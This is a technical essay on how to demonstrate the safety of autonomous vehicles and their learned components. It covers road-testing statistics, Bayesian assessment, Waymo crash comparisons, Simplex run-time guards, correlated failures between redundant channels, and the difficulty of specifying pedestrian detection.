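The safety target for cars, matching human drivers, is much easier to test than the target for aircraft. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, uses the zero-failure rule to show that automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a death rate no higher than the human one. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same claim about injuries would need only 3.9 million miles without one.

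Automated cars will be involved in some deaths, however, so a realistic test has to allow for them. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if a fleet's true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement with 95% confidence. If the rate were only 5% lower, it would have to drive 215 billion miles.

These totals depend heavily on how much safer the cars are. If the true death rate were 80% lower, a test of about 580 million miles that allowed up to two deaths would give the same confidence and succeed about 87% of the time. A large improvement in the death rate could be measurable within a few years, though small ones may never be.

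### Combining a clean record with earlier evidence

The RAND calculation leaves out everything engineers knew about the car before road testing, which Bayesian inference can include. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, then updates these probabilities with the test results. The initial probabilities are called the prior. Few assessors could defend a complete prior, and when failures are very rare, the test results change it only a little, so an overoptimistic prior can lead to an unsafe conclusion.

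Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less of the assessor, who states one or two beliefs that the evidence can support. The method then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favourable answer.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to the RAND example. They suppose an assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that the car meets its design goal, a death rate one hundredth of the human rate. That confidence might come from a simple backup system that engineers have verified by conventional methods. If no deaths occur in the test, the least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate, where an unsafe car is hardest to detect.

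A car at the goal has about a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car just above the human rate has about a 47% chance. After such a record, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is:

(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 0.95

This requires a quarter of the miles in the RAND calculation. An assessor who started with only 10% confidence would need 476 million miles, well above the RAND figure.

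The prior reduces the number of miles required. In the favourable case, the driving raised the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who started at 95% would need no miles. The safety argument therefore rests mainly on the evidence for the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that initial confidence on how similar systems with similar verification have performed, but there is little such history for learned perception.

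By the same method, a single death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The least favourable prior then assumes that any car that meets the goal has one death in 10¹⁵ miles, so one death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior chosen as the worst case for one question can be too optimistic for another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) is about how likely software is to keep running without failure, and the worst case for that question has to be worked out separately.

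### What driverless fleets have shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and its cars have driven enough miles to measure all but the rarest outcomes.

The most recent independent comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), with Eric Teoh as lead author. It compares about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. Companies have to report far more minor crashes than people do, so the researchers counted only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars.

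Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covered 170.7 million driverless miles by December 2025. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human rate to account for the roughly 32% that are not reported to police.

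| Author | Outcome | Fleet's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | Crash serious enough to report to the police | 64 | 200 | 68% | 59–75% |
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 122 | 666 | 82% | 78–85% |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 48 | 278 | 83% | 77–87% |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 3 | 38 | 92% | 77–98% |

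The reductions and the figure of 64 are as published, and the other counts and the intervals are estimated from published figures. The intervals are calculated as if the human rate were exact, so they reflect only chance variation in the fleet's crashes. IIHS gives no intervals in its announcement, and Waymo plots its own as error bars.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* reports that the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers.

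The choice of benchmark may matter more than chance. IIHS found a much smaller reduction in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix (76%), while Waymo reports the opposite pattern for injury crashes, with reductions of 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. The two analyses count different kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighted benchmark for San Francisco is almost four times the one for Phoenix. Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety engineer, points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that human crash rates vary with many factors and that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering benchmark. Since an outside body using a different benchmark also found a large overall reduction, the benchmark probably affects the size of Waymo's advantage more than whether there is one.

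Waymo's figures don't establish whether its fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers, because they combine deaths with serious injuries. According to EVwire, the figures reached 220 million miles in March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes in the combined category. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths over that distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would still have a 9% chance of completing it without a death. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it probably passed 275 million miles in the summer of 2026, but that total would support the zero-failure claim only if the fleet had been involved in no deaths.

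Results for single cities can also look stronger than they are. Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injury or death in Austin, but the human benchmark predicts only about two such crashes there. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about one time in seven. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so this calculation is not possible for them.

Nearly all this evidence also came from cars already carrying passengers, so a regulator who insisted on it before approval would never receive it. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend pilot schemes, with rules that change as the evidence comes in. Bishop and colleagues similarly propose deploying in stages, so that few people are exposed while confidence is low and each safe period justifies a somewhat larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle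 Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how this approach uses conservative Bayesian inference to set the pace of deployment.

### From the whole car to the learned component

Crash rates measure the whole service, including its maps, lidar, radar, driving policy and remote support staff. A neural network that often misses people in camera images at night might never cause a crash, because the lidar detects them. A car with a very good network might still crash because its planner brakes too late. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence about its service in its present cities, but weak evidence about any one network inside it. Another manufacturer could not claim the same safety just by installing the same pedestrian detector.

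Engineers have to record a component's own decisions to assess it statistically. Salako and Muhammad show how this could work for a monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. Each decision counts as one trial. Engineers group the trials by conditions, such as daytime driving in dry weather at junctions with traffic lights, and establish afterwards what the right decision was in each one.

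It can be difficult to establish whether a monitor's decision was correct. If the monitor allows a movement, the next few seconds usually show whether the movement was safe. But if it brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Engineers then have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on their model of the other road users.

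In one illustration, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two false alarms and two missed hazards. At 95% confidence, two misses support a claim that the miss rate is at most about one in 8,000 decisions. A monitor that made ten decisions a second would make 8,000 in less than 14 minutes, and those decisions, like successive video frames, would not be independent.

The log must also record whether each failure was a miss or a false alarm. An assessor who knows only that there were four failures might try to compensate with pessimistic assumptions, but Salako and Muhammad find that this can still lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

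A component's overall failure rate depends on how often it encounters each type of situation, so *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure probability for each type. If a detector fails more often in rain, engineers can recalculate its overall rate for a wetter city. The recalculation accounts only for differences they have thought to record, and some situations may have too little data for a useful estimate.

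A whole car's safety record doesn't automatically transfer to a new city or a new software version either. Zhao and colleagues return to their assessor, who has seen the car drive 69 million miles without a death in one city, and ask how many more such miles it needs in a second city to support the same claim there. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs none. At 99% confidence it needs another 19 million, and at 80% another 170 million. The 170 million exceeds what the first city required because the assessor's strong belief in the design goal applied only to the first city.

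### Many rare surprises

Koopman has also argued that road driving may involve a very large number of surprises, each rare. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because the rare cases together make up a substantial share of the total.

Suppose two cars each have one dangerous failure per 100,000 miles. The first has ten faults, each causing a failure once every million miles. The second has 10,000 faults, each causing a failure once every billion miles. Over ten million miles, each car will fail about 100 times. The first car's developers will almost certainly see all ten faults and can fix them. The second car's developers will see about 100 different faults, and fixing them all will reduce the failure rate by only 1%. Halving the rate would take roughly 700 million miles, even if every fix worked and caused no new faults.

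This is a serious objection to the idea that developers can make a car safe by driving it and fixing whatever goes wrong, but less of an objection to measuring the car's safety. Both cars have the same total failure rate, and a test of a given length estimates it equally well for both. The total matters more to the public than the number of separate causes. A fleet that injures 80% fewer people is a large improvement, even if every remaining injury has a different cause that nobody foresaw.

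This reply has two limits. First, total crash counts are informative only about kinds of harm that have had time to occur. If one of the rare surprises could kill dozens of people, for instance by making many cars fail at once, years of good averages might contain no sign of it.

A good total can also hide harm to a particular group. Koopman gives the transfer of risk from some people to others, along with negligent driving, as reasons why a low average may not be acceptable. For example, a fleet could protect its passengers and endanger cyclists. Waymo's data give some reassurance, with 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 85% fewer involving cyclists and 81% fewer involving motorcyclists. For smaller groups, such as wheelchair users, there may be too few crashes to tell whether they are safer.

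### Sampling where exhaustive checking is possible

Sampling is a poor way to find copying errors in a network that copies a table. If engineers checked 3,000 random grid points from HCAS, the simplified collision-avoidance model, and all were correct, they could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of its points were wrong. More than 2,000 advisories could still be wrong, and checking every point would find them all.

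Engineers still need operational data to test the assumptions behind the table, because a sweep doesn't check them. If flight records show, for instance, that pilots often turn several seconds later than the designers assumed, engineers would have to recalculate the table and repeat the sweep. The records also show how often different encounters occur, which engineers need to know to make simulations realistic. Near-collisions are too rare to provide much direct evidence that the system prevents them, but late responses and sensor errors are common enough to measure.

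## The case for limiting trust in the learned component

Testing cannot establish a failure rate of one in a billion hours for any software, learned or conventional, but engineers can read conventional code and explain why it behaves as it does. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, base their position on this difference. They hold that engineers need a near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore argue that a system's safety should depend as little as possible on its learned components. Designers can reduce this dependence by adding guards, which are simpler components that check the learned ones and override them when necessary.

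The argument applies even to very good learned components, because a pedestrian detector might outperform every conventional program and still fail in ways its developers cannot predict. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that testing is not enough, because assessors also need to know how a system works and how it fails. A guard that monitors the learned component can be small enough for assessors to understand in this way. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that a guard gets no harder to verify as the controller it monitors grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to verify it again when that controller changes.

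The premise is weakest for a network that copies a table, because engineers can check it exhaustively and correct its errors with a Safety Net. The dependability view matters more for components that engineers cannot check exhaustively.

### Simplex and run-time assurance

The standard pattern for a guard is called Simplex. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces it with two sorting programs, a fast, unverified one and a slow one that engineers have proved correct. The system runs the fast program with a timer and lets it reorder the items but not change them. It then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the final list is always correct.

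A controller's commands are harder to check, because engineers often cannot tell whether a particular command is the right one. Simplex uses an easier test, which is whether a trusted backup could still keep the system safe after the command. It works as follows:

1. The untrusted controller proposes an action, such as an acceleration.
2. A monitor predicts the resulting state and checks whether it is recoverable, meaning that the backup could keep the system within its safety limits from then on.
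3. If the state is recoverable, a switch passes the action on. Otherwise, the switch gives control to the backup.
4. The backup keeps control until the system is well inside the limit, when the untrusted controller may take over again.

The system has to switch before it leaves the recoverable region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule for deciding when. Engineers work out how far the state can move in one time step and shrink the recoverable region by that margin. The system then switches whenever its state is outside the smaller region.

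Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its secondary controller uses the simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in a state from which the secondary controller could still stabilise it.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) turns the pattern into requirements for uncrewed aircraft. ASTM, an international standards body, calls the method run-time assurance. The monitor, switch and backup must all meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires, while the untrusted function can be a neural network or an off-the-shelf program. Designers set an outer limit on acceptable behaviour and an inner threshold at which the backup takes over. The gap between them must leave enough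 time for every step from sensor reading to the end of recovery. Designers must also work out where both the monitor and the backup are effective, and restrict the system's operation accordingly.

F-16 fighters carry a guard of this type, with the human pilot as the untrusted controller. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the guard rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

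Engineers do not always have to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that proof with checks while the system is running. In one case study, neural networks prevent collisions in groups of F-16s, and the researchers prove that the whole system is safe even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

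### When the backup has to brake

Suppose a learned planner is driving a car at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. The backup is a short program that brakes at 6 m/s². Up to half a second can pass before the brakes take hold, including the wait for the monitor's next check, and the planner might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. Engineers also allow 3 metres for errors in the measured distance. The backup must take over when the distance to the lorry falls to:

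d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b) + m

Here v is the speed, t the delay, a the planner's worst acceleration, b the braking and m the margin. The first two terms give the distance covered during the delay, and the third gives the distance covered while braking from the higher speed of 21 metres a second:

d = 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 + 3 = 50 metres

As long as the lorry is further away than this distance, the planner can keep control, however bad its next command is. A monitor that checked only for collisions would be useless, because at 30 metres the car has hit nothing but would need 33 metres to stop, even if it braked instantly.

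The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the formula. If rain halves the braking deceleration to 3 m/s², the switching distance rises to about 87 metres, and a guard that still switched at 50 metres would act too late.

### When the guard depends on perception

The position of the lorry is the only part of this calculation that does not come from physics. ASTM requires the monitor and the backup to use only assured data. An "input manager" can produce such data from unassured sources by checking that values are in range and consistent with each other. These checks would catch a compass heading of 400 degrees, but they could easily miss the omission of a pedestrian from a list of detected objects, because the list would still be a valid description of an empty road.

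If the detector first reports a pedestrian at 40 metres, the guard reacts immediately, but in the worst case the car still hits the person at about 9 metres a second (33 km/h). The guard does not brake at all if the detector never reports the pedestrian.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that an autonomous vehicle acts on a model of the world built by learned perception, and that, on the dependability view, nobody can assure that this model is accurate. A guard on the planner can take the model as given and apply physics to it, but a guard on the pedestrian detector has to find pedestrians itself, which usually requires more machine learning.

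The guard's task is sometimes easier than the detector's. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and a conventional program can check whether any echoes come from inside the car's path without identifying what reflected them. But such a guard might brake for a cloud of steam, and it would not slow down for a child on the pavement who is about to run into the road, because that requires a component that can recognise a child.

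Where a guard does need learned perception, Bloomfield and Rushby look for ways to reduce the trust placed in it. One is to use different kinds of sensors, since radar can still measure distance when low sun blinds a camera. Another is to use different models, for example with different architectures and training data, in the hope that they will make different mistakes.

They also suggest "micro-ODDs", narrow subdivisions of the operational design domain, such as a dry motorway in daylight with no roadworks. A guard for one micro-ODD has less to recognise, and its developers can test it there much more thoroughly. But the car may need perception to tell which micro-ODD it is in, just as it may for the whole ODD. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include a separate guard for the environment in their safety-argument templates for the UK defence laboratory Dstl. Micro-ODDs can also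 require more testing in total. By the zero-failure rule, supporting a claim of at most one missed hazard in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a miss, or about 3 million if the claim has to hold separately in each of 100 micro-ODDs.

The car can also check its perception against a predicted scene. Traffic changes little in a tenth of a second, so the car can use its current model of the scene to predict what its sensors should report next. If it is tracking a cyclist 20 metres ahead and the next frame contains no cyclist, something has probably gone wrong. This check could catch sudden errors like the one in the York illustration, where the system classified an object as probably a pedestrian in one frame and probably a road sign in the next.

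Checking the detector's report against a predicted scene works less well for a pedestrian the detector has never noticed. The predicted scene doesn't include that person, so a report of an empty road matches it. Predicting the raw sensor readings would help, because lidar echoes from the pedestrian would not match those predicted for an empty lane. But spray and falling leaves would also cause mismatches, and the car would have to tell them apart from a person.

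### How much a second channel adds

Suppose a detector and its guard each miss one hazard in 10,000. If their failures are independent, they both miss the same hazard once in 100 million. If a tenth of each one's failures are shared, they fail together about once in 100,000, a thousand times as often. With p for the failure probability of each channel and β for the shared fraction, the chance that both fail is approximately:

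βp + (1 − β)²p²

In this case the first term is 10⁻⁵ and the second is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, so shared failures account for nearly the whole total. If the shared fraction stays the same, making both channels ten times more reliable makes the pair only about ten times more reliable, rather than the hundred times it would be if failures were independent.

Two channels with no fault in common can still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because the same scenes can be hard for both. Suppose 1% of scenes are hard, and each channel fails in 1% of the hard scenes and never in the others. Each channel then fails in one scene in 10,000. Even if their failures are independent within the hard scenes, both fail in one scene in a million, which is 100 times the rate if their failures were independent across all scenes.

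Bloomfield and Rushby warn that nobody can validate the independence needed to multiply two channels' failure probabilities. The arithmetic supports them. If each channel fails once in 10,000 trials and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. Under the zero-failure rule, showing directly that the pair fails together less often than that takes 300 million trials. Engineers could instead try to show that fewer than one in 10,000 of one channel's failures are shared, but they would have to observe 30,000 failures of that channel, none shared by the other, which also takes 300 million trials.

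Assuming independence is just as risky for repeated observations by a single detector. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching another that has stopped. The tracking software drops its track of the stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed 2% of frames independently, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be about 2 × 10⁻²⁴. A safety case should not use that figure, because successive frames are not independent.

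### Measured evidence of shared errors

Shared failures were a problem long before machine learning. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) draws on a 1986 NASA-funded experiment in which pairs of different programs performed the same missile-detection task. The paper identifies the correlation between failures as the key factor in how much diversity helps.

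Recent measurements show strong correlations between the results of different learned models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compares 17 models that answer questions about images. The question-by-question correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family of related models and 0.53 between families. Together, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters.

*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tests ten models that label each pixel of a hyperspectral image, which records many wavelengths of light. The errors of each pair of models overlapped by 47% on average, and by 54% among the four strongest. In one training run, all ten models mislabelled the same 1,779 pixels, and they mislabelled 1,156 of these in all five runs. Almost all the pixels that every model mislabelled belonged to two classes, and the confusion came from their spectra. A new architecture probably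 cannot recover a distinction that the sensor data barely contain, so a different kind of sensor may help more than a different network.

Better models might not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to agree more often when they are both wrong. If vision models follow the same pattern, upgrading both channels would reduce their individual failure rates but increase the fraction of failures they share. None of these three studies concerns driving, so their figures do not estimate β for a car.

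*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a more direct method. It runs a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same labelled frames and records whether both, one or neither found each object. Suppose each detector missed 1,000 of 10,000 objects. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 100 of the same objects. If both missed 400 of the same objects, 40% of each detector's misses would be shared. Some shared misses are likely because a distant object returns fewer lidar points and fills fewer pixels. The method cannot count objects that the human labellers also missed.

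Different sensors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the scene. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that freezes or delays sensor data before the car combines it. It also describes faults in which bad conditions coincide with a worn or misaligned sensor. The resulting errors can look like ordinary clutter, and detectors designed for single faults may miss them.

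A second channel is still worth having. In the example where the channels share a tenth of their failures, adding the second makes a missed hazard ten times less likely, and about 300,000 trials without a joint failure would support that claim. If the channels failed independently, a missed hazard would be 10,000 times less likely, but engineers should not claim that improvement without evidence.

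### Needless stops

Critics object that guards will stop vehicles needlessly. If a guard makes ten checks a second and raises one false alarm per million checks, it would cause a needless stop about once every 28 hours of driving. On a fast road, sudden braking could cause a crash. A cautious guard can also prevent useful behaviour. If it were designed to allow for a child running out from behind every parked car, the vehicle would have to drive very slowly down most residential streets.

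Adding a second channel requires a rule for combining the two. A car that brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian will miss fewer people but will brake for the false alarms of both. Requiring both channels to agree will reduce false alarms but increase misses.

Bloomfield and Rushby respond by proposing several layers of guards, so that a crude intervention is the last resort. In the braking example, a more capable guard could start braking gently, at 2 m/s², when the lorry was about 124 metres away. The simplest and best-assured guard would brake hard at 50 metres only if the gentler one had failed. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that change a command as little as safety allows, for example by reducing the planner's acceleration without taking over completely. ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent rapid switching back and forth.

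These measures make false alarms less disruptive, but the guard still has to trade them against misses. Reducing both requires better perception.

The learned component also has to be reasonably good, because its failures determine how often the system relies on the guard. Suppose a planner heads into danger once every 1,000 hours and the guard fails on one in 10,000 of those occasions, independently of the planner. On average, there will be an accident every 10 million hours, or every million hours if the planner is ten times worse. ASTM accordingly tells designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design.

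### End-to-end driving models

An end-to-end driving model turns sensor data directly into steering and braking commands. It doesn't have to produce a separate list of objects, so engineers may have nothing to compare with the lidar data and no place to set a limit on the perception errors that a planner must tolerate. Developers can train the model to produce such a list too, but its steering may not depend on it.

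Bloomfield and Rushby place systems on a continuum from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". They observe that as AI does more of the work, developers tend to rely more on making the AI itself trustworthy, but they think this provides little credible assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby would still treat the model as an untrusted black box and check it from outside.

Even an end-to-end model has to send commands to the car, and a guard can still check each one with the same braking formula, because Simplex does not require anyone to understand the controller. However, the guard needs to know the distance to the lorry, and the model may no longer supply it. The developers then have to build a second perception system for the guard, and much of that system would probably be learned.

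End-to-end models can therefore still be guarded, but the guard is harder to build. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards will have to use AI, and call for research on AI-based guards that differ from the systems they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable. To demonstrate that for a pedestrian detector, engineers first have to agree on what counts as a correct detection.

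## Can a perception task be specified?

Both a guard for a pedestrian detector and a test of the detector need a rule for deciding when a detection is correct. "Detect every pedestrian" is too vague to be that rule, because two engineers could apply it to the same video and disagree about hundreds of frames.

### What "detect every pedestrian" leaves open

Even the word "pedestrian" is hard to define. In 2018, an automated test car killed a person pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Ryan and McDermid recall in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that the system kept changing its classification of the person and lost the information about their path. A specification has to state whether "pedestrian" includes someone pushing a bicycle, someone in a wheelchair, a passenger half out of a taxi, or a reflection in a shop window.

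The specification also has to state how much of a person must be visible before the system is required to detect them. Suppose a camera shows an object one metre tall as 1,000 pixels high at a distance of one metre. An adult of 1.7 metres is then 34 pixels high at 50 metres and 17 at 100. If a parked car hides the lower half of someone 100 metres away, eight or nine rows of pixels remain. A very strict rule would require detections that no camera could support, while a detector could satisfy a lax rule and still miss a child whose head shows above a bonnet.

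The tolerable error in position depends on how the car uses the position estimate. The braking guard described earlier allowed 3 metres for errors in distance, which is too much for a car that passes people with one metre of clearance. *Perception contracts* derive the tolerance from the controller's requirements, as in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026).

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adds the number of consecutive misses that the system can tolerate, and writes the whole requirement as a contract:

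for every input i, if A(i) then G(i, M(i))

A is a set of assumptions about the situation, M(i) is the system's output, and G is the guarantee. For instance, if a person is within 50 metres and at least half visible, the detector must report someone within one metre of the true position. Burton would accept a system that keeps the guarantee in a large enough share of the situations that meet the assumptions, weighted by how often each occurs, and does not expect proof for every input. If 80% of driving meets the assumptions, and the detector keeps its guarantee in 79.2% of all driving, the share is 79.2/80, or 99%. He admits that nobody can know the frequencies exactly for a task like driving, so any such share is an approximation.

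Engineers can derive parts of the contract from hazards, as in AMLAS and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025) does this for a system that keeps a car in the centre of its motorway lane. A hazard analysis can show why missing a pedestrian at 50 metres matters, but someone still has to choose how many misses are acceptable. If nobody writes down what counts as a pedestrian, the people who label the training images decide case by case.

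A contract like Burton's describes the scene, but the detector receives only pixels. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) explain why this prevents a proof. To state the requirement over images, engineers would have to describe every image that contains a pedestrian and where the pedestrian is in it. A method that could extract that information from an image without error would already be a perfect detector. Burton and Herd make a related point when they call "pedestrian" an emergent phenomenon from the perspective of pixel values.

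The argument is sound, but engineers can still test the contract on any scene where they know the truth from another source, such as a staged test with an actor at a measured position. They lack a definition that a verifier could apply to unlabelled images. Researchers have proposed several partial solutions to this problem.

### Lists of operating conditions

An ODD taxonomy is a structured list of operating conditions, such as road layout, weather and the presence of other road users. It helps to specify the assumptions, A, but not the guarantee, because a condition such as "urban roads in light rain" doesn't define what the detector must do.

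In *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2020), Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues argue that even the assumptions about a vehicle's environment will always be incomplete. Motorways are comparatively simple, but designers might still overlook extreme weather or a cyclist riding there illegally. Because anything physically possible can happen, Marko and colleagues consider every division into relevant and irrelevant conditions "inherently wrong", though they accept that engineers need one to write a finite specification.

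"Inherently wrong" is too strong for safety purposes. A list can omit meteorite strikes without making a car noticeably more dangerous. Only omissions frequent or harmful enough to affect the risk matter, and a taxonomy does not show how many of those remain.

A list can also divide the conditions in the wrong places. *CUBICS* estimates a detector's failure probability separately for situations such as a windy night without rain, and assumes that the probability is roughly constant within each. It also records how much evidence supports each estimate. The usual measure of uncertainty for a pass-or-fail outcome is 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of observations, so eight observations give 0.2 and 198 give 0.01. An engineer can use this measure to see which situations need more testing, but it shrinks just as fast when a situation mixes two very different failure rates.

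Suppose a detector misses 20% of people whose clothes blend into the background and 1% of everyone else. If 5% of people blend in, whatever the weather, the detector misses 1.95% of people in both rain and dry weather, so it appears to behave consistently. In a district where 25% of people blend in, it misses 5.75%, although every condition on the list is the same.

### The network's own operating domain

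Ryan and McDermid's SAFECOMP 2024 position paper takes this worry further. People describe a domain in terms of roads, rain and road users, but a neural network responds to arrays of numbers, so the conditions that people find difficult, such as fog, need not be the ones in which the network fails. The paper shows a piece of street art that YOLOv5, a widely used detector, labelled as a bus. Few people would have listed street art as a hazard. Ryan and McDermid warn that more detailed lists and more training data will at best "plug a few more holes", and may create false confidence.

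One proposal is to examine the trained network to find out where it works. Engineers would translate the results into terms a safety analyst can use, then deal with the gaps. They would retrain the network only if a gap posed a severe enough risk and the rest of the system offered no better remedy.

An obvious objection is that collecting data requires human descriptions. A test driver can follow an instruction to record wet streets at night, but not one to record inputs from a certain region of a network's internal numbers. Regulators and passengers also need to know, in ordinary words, where a car may drive. Ryan and McDermid accept much of this, since their own process starts with the human description and uses it to design the network. They object to relying too heavily on that description during verification.

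Ryan and McDermid are right on that narrower point, as the example of people who blend into the background shows. A description can help in choosing where to collect data and still be a poor guide to where the detector fails. But their remedy is also limited, because a map of where a network works describes only that network and can't be used to decide what the network should do. If a detector misses people in wheelchairs, the map might show the gap, but only someone who already thinks the detector should find them would call it a fault. The map would also need checking after each retraining. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible their approach is.

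### Local robustness around given images

Local robustness avoids the need to define a pedestrian. Take an image x₀ that the team already has, and let C(x) be the network's output for an image x. The network is locally robust at x₀ if:

C(x₀ + δ) = C(x₀) for every change δ whose size is at most ε

One common measure of size is the largest change to any pixel. The images within ε of x₀ then form a small box with exact limits, which a verifier can handle as it would ranges of distances and angles. Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite verification results in which a network for handwritten digits was robust on 97% of images for changes of up to 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. For small colour photographs, a similar network reached only 50% for changes of up to 0.006, which is about one and a half of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. Verifiers have since become able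 to handle much larger networks, but they still prove the same kind of property.

The definition compares the network's output on nearby images with its output at x₀, so such a proof does not establish that the network perceives correctly, even at x₀. If the network classifies a road as empty when someone is standing in it, a successful proof shows that it will make the same error on every nearby image. Engineers can require the true label instead, but a person has to supply it, and people mislabel images too.

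The measure of distance causes a subtler problem. In a greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a distant pedestrian might cover 100 pixels. Painting the pedestrian out might change each of those pixels by 100 levels, which gives a mean squared error of 100 × 100² / 1,000,000, or 1. Brightening the whole image by 10 levels gives an error of 100. By this measure, the slightly brighter image is a hundred times further from the original than the image without the pedestrian. Limiting the largest change to any pixel avoids this problem, but a limit of one and a half levels excludes the brighter image as well as the one without the pedestrian, along with nearly every change that sun or rain would cause.

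Local proofs also leave all other images uncovered, and engineers can't just extend the property to every image. The global version would require any two images within ε of each other to get the same output, which Girard-Satabin and colleagues call intractable to verify. It would also be undesirable, because a long chain of tiny changes can turn any photograph into any other. If no single step could change the output, the network would have to give the same answer for a crowded crossing and an empty road.

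Local robustness is still worth proving where small disturbances are a real hazard, such as noise from a camera sensor. Burton lists robustness among the properties that a contract should include, next to accuracy and well-judged confidence. (If a detector reports 100 objects with a confidence of 0.8 each, about 80 should be real.)

### What people can still recognise

People can recognise a car through frost or blur that changes nearly every pixel. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses this ability to set the limits of a requirement. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the network's either.

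They chose eight changes, including frost, blur, reduced contrast and JPEG compression artefacts, from a checklist of hazards in computer vision. Instead of pixel distance, they used a score for visible change based on existing measures of image quality. The score is 0 if a change is invisible or improves the image, and approaches 1 as the image loses its information.

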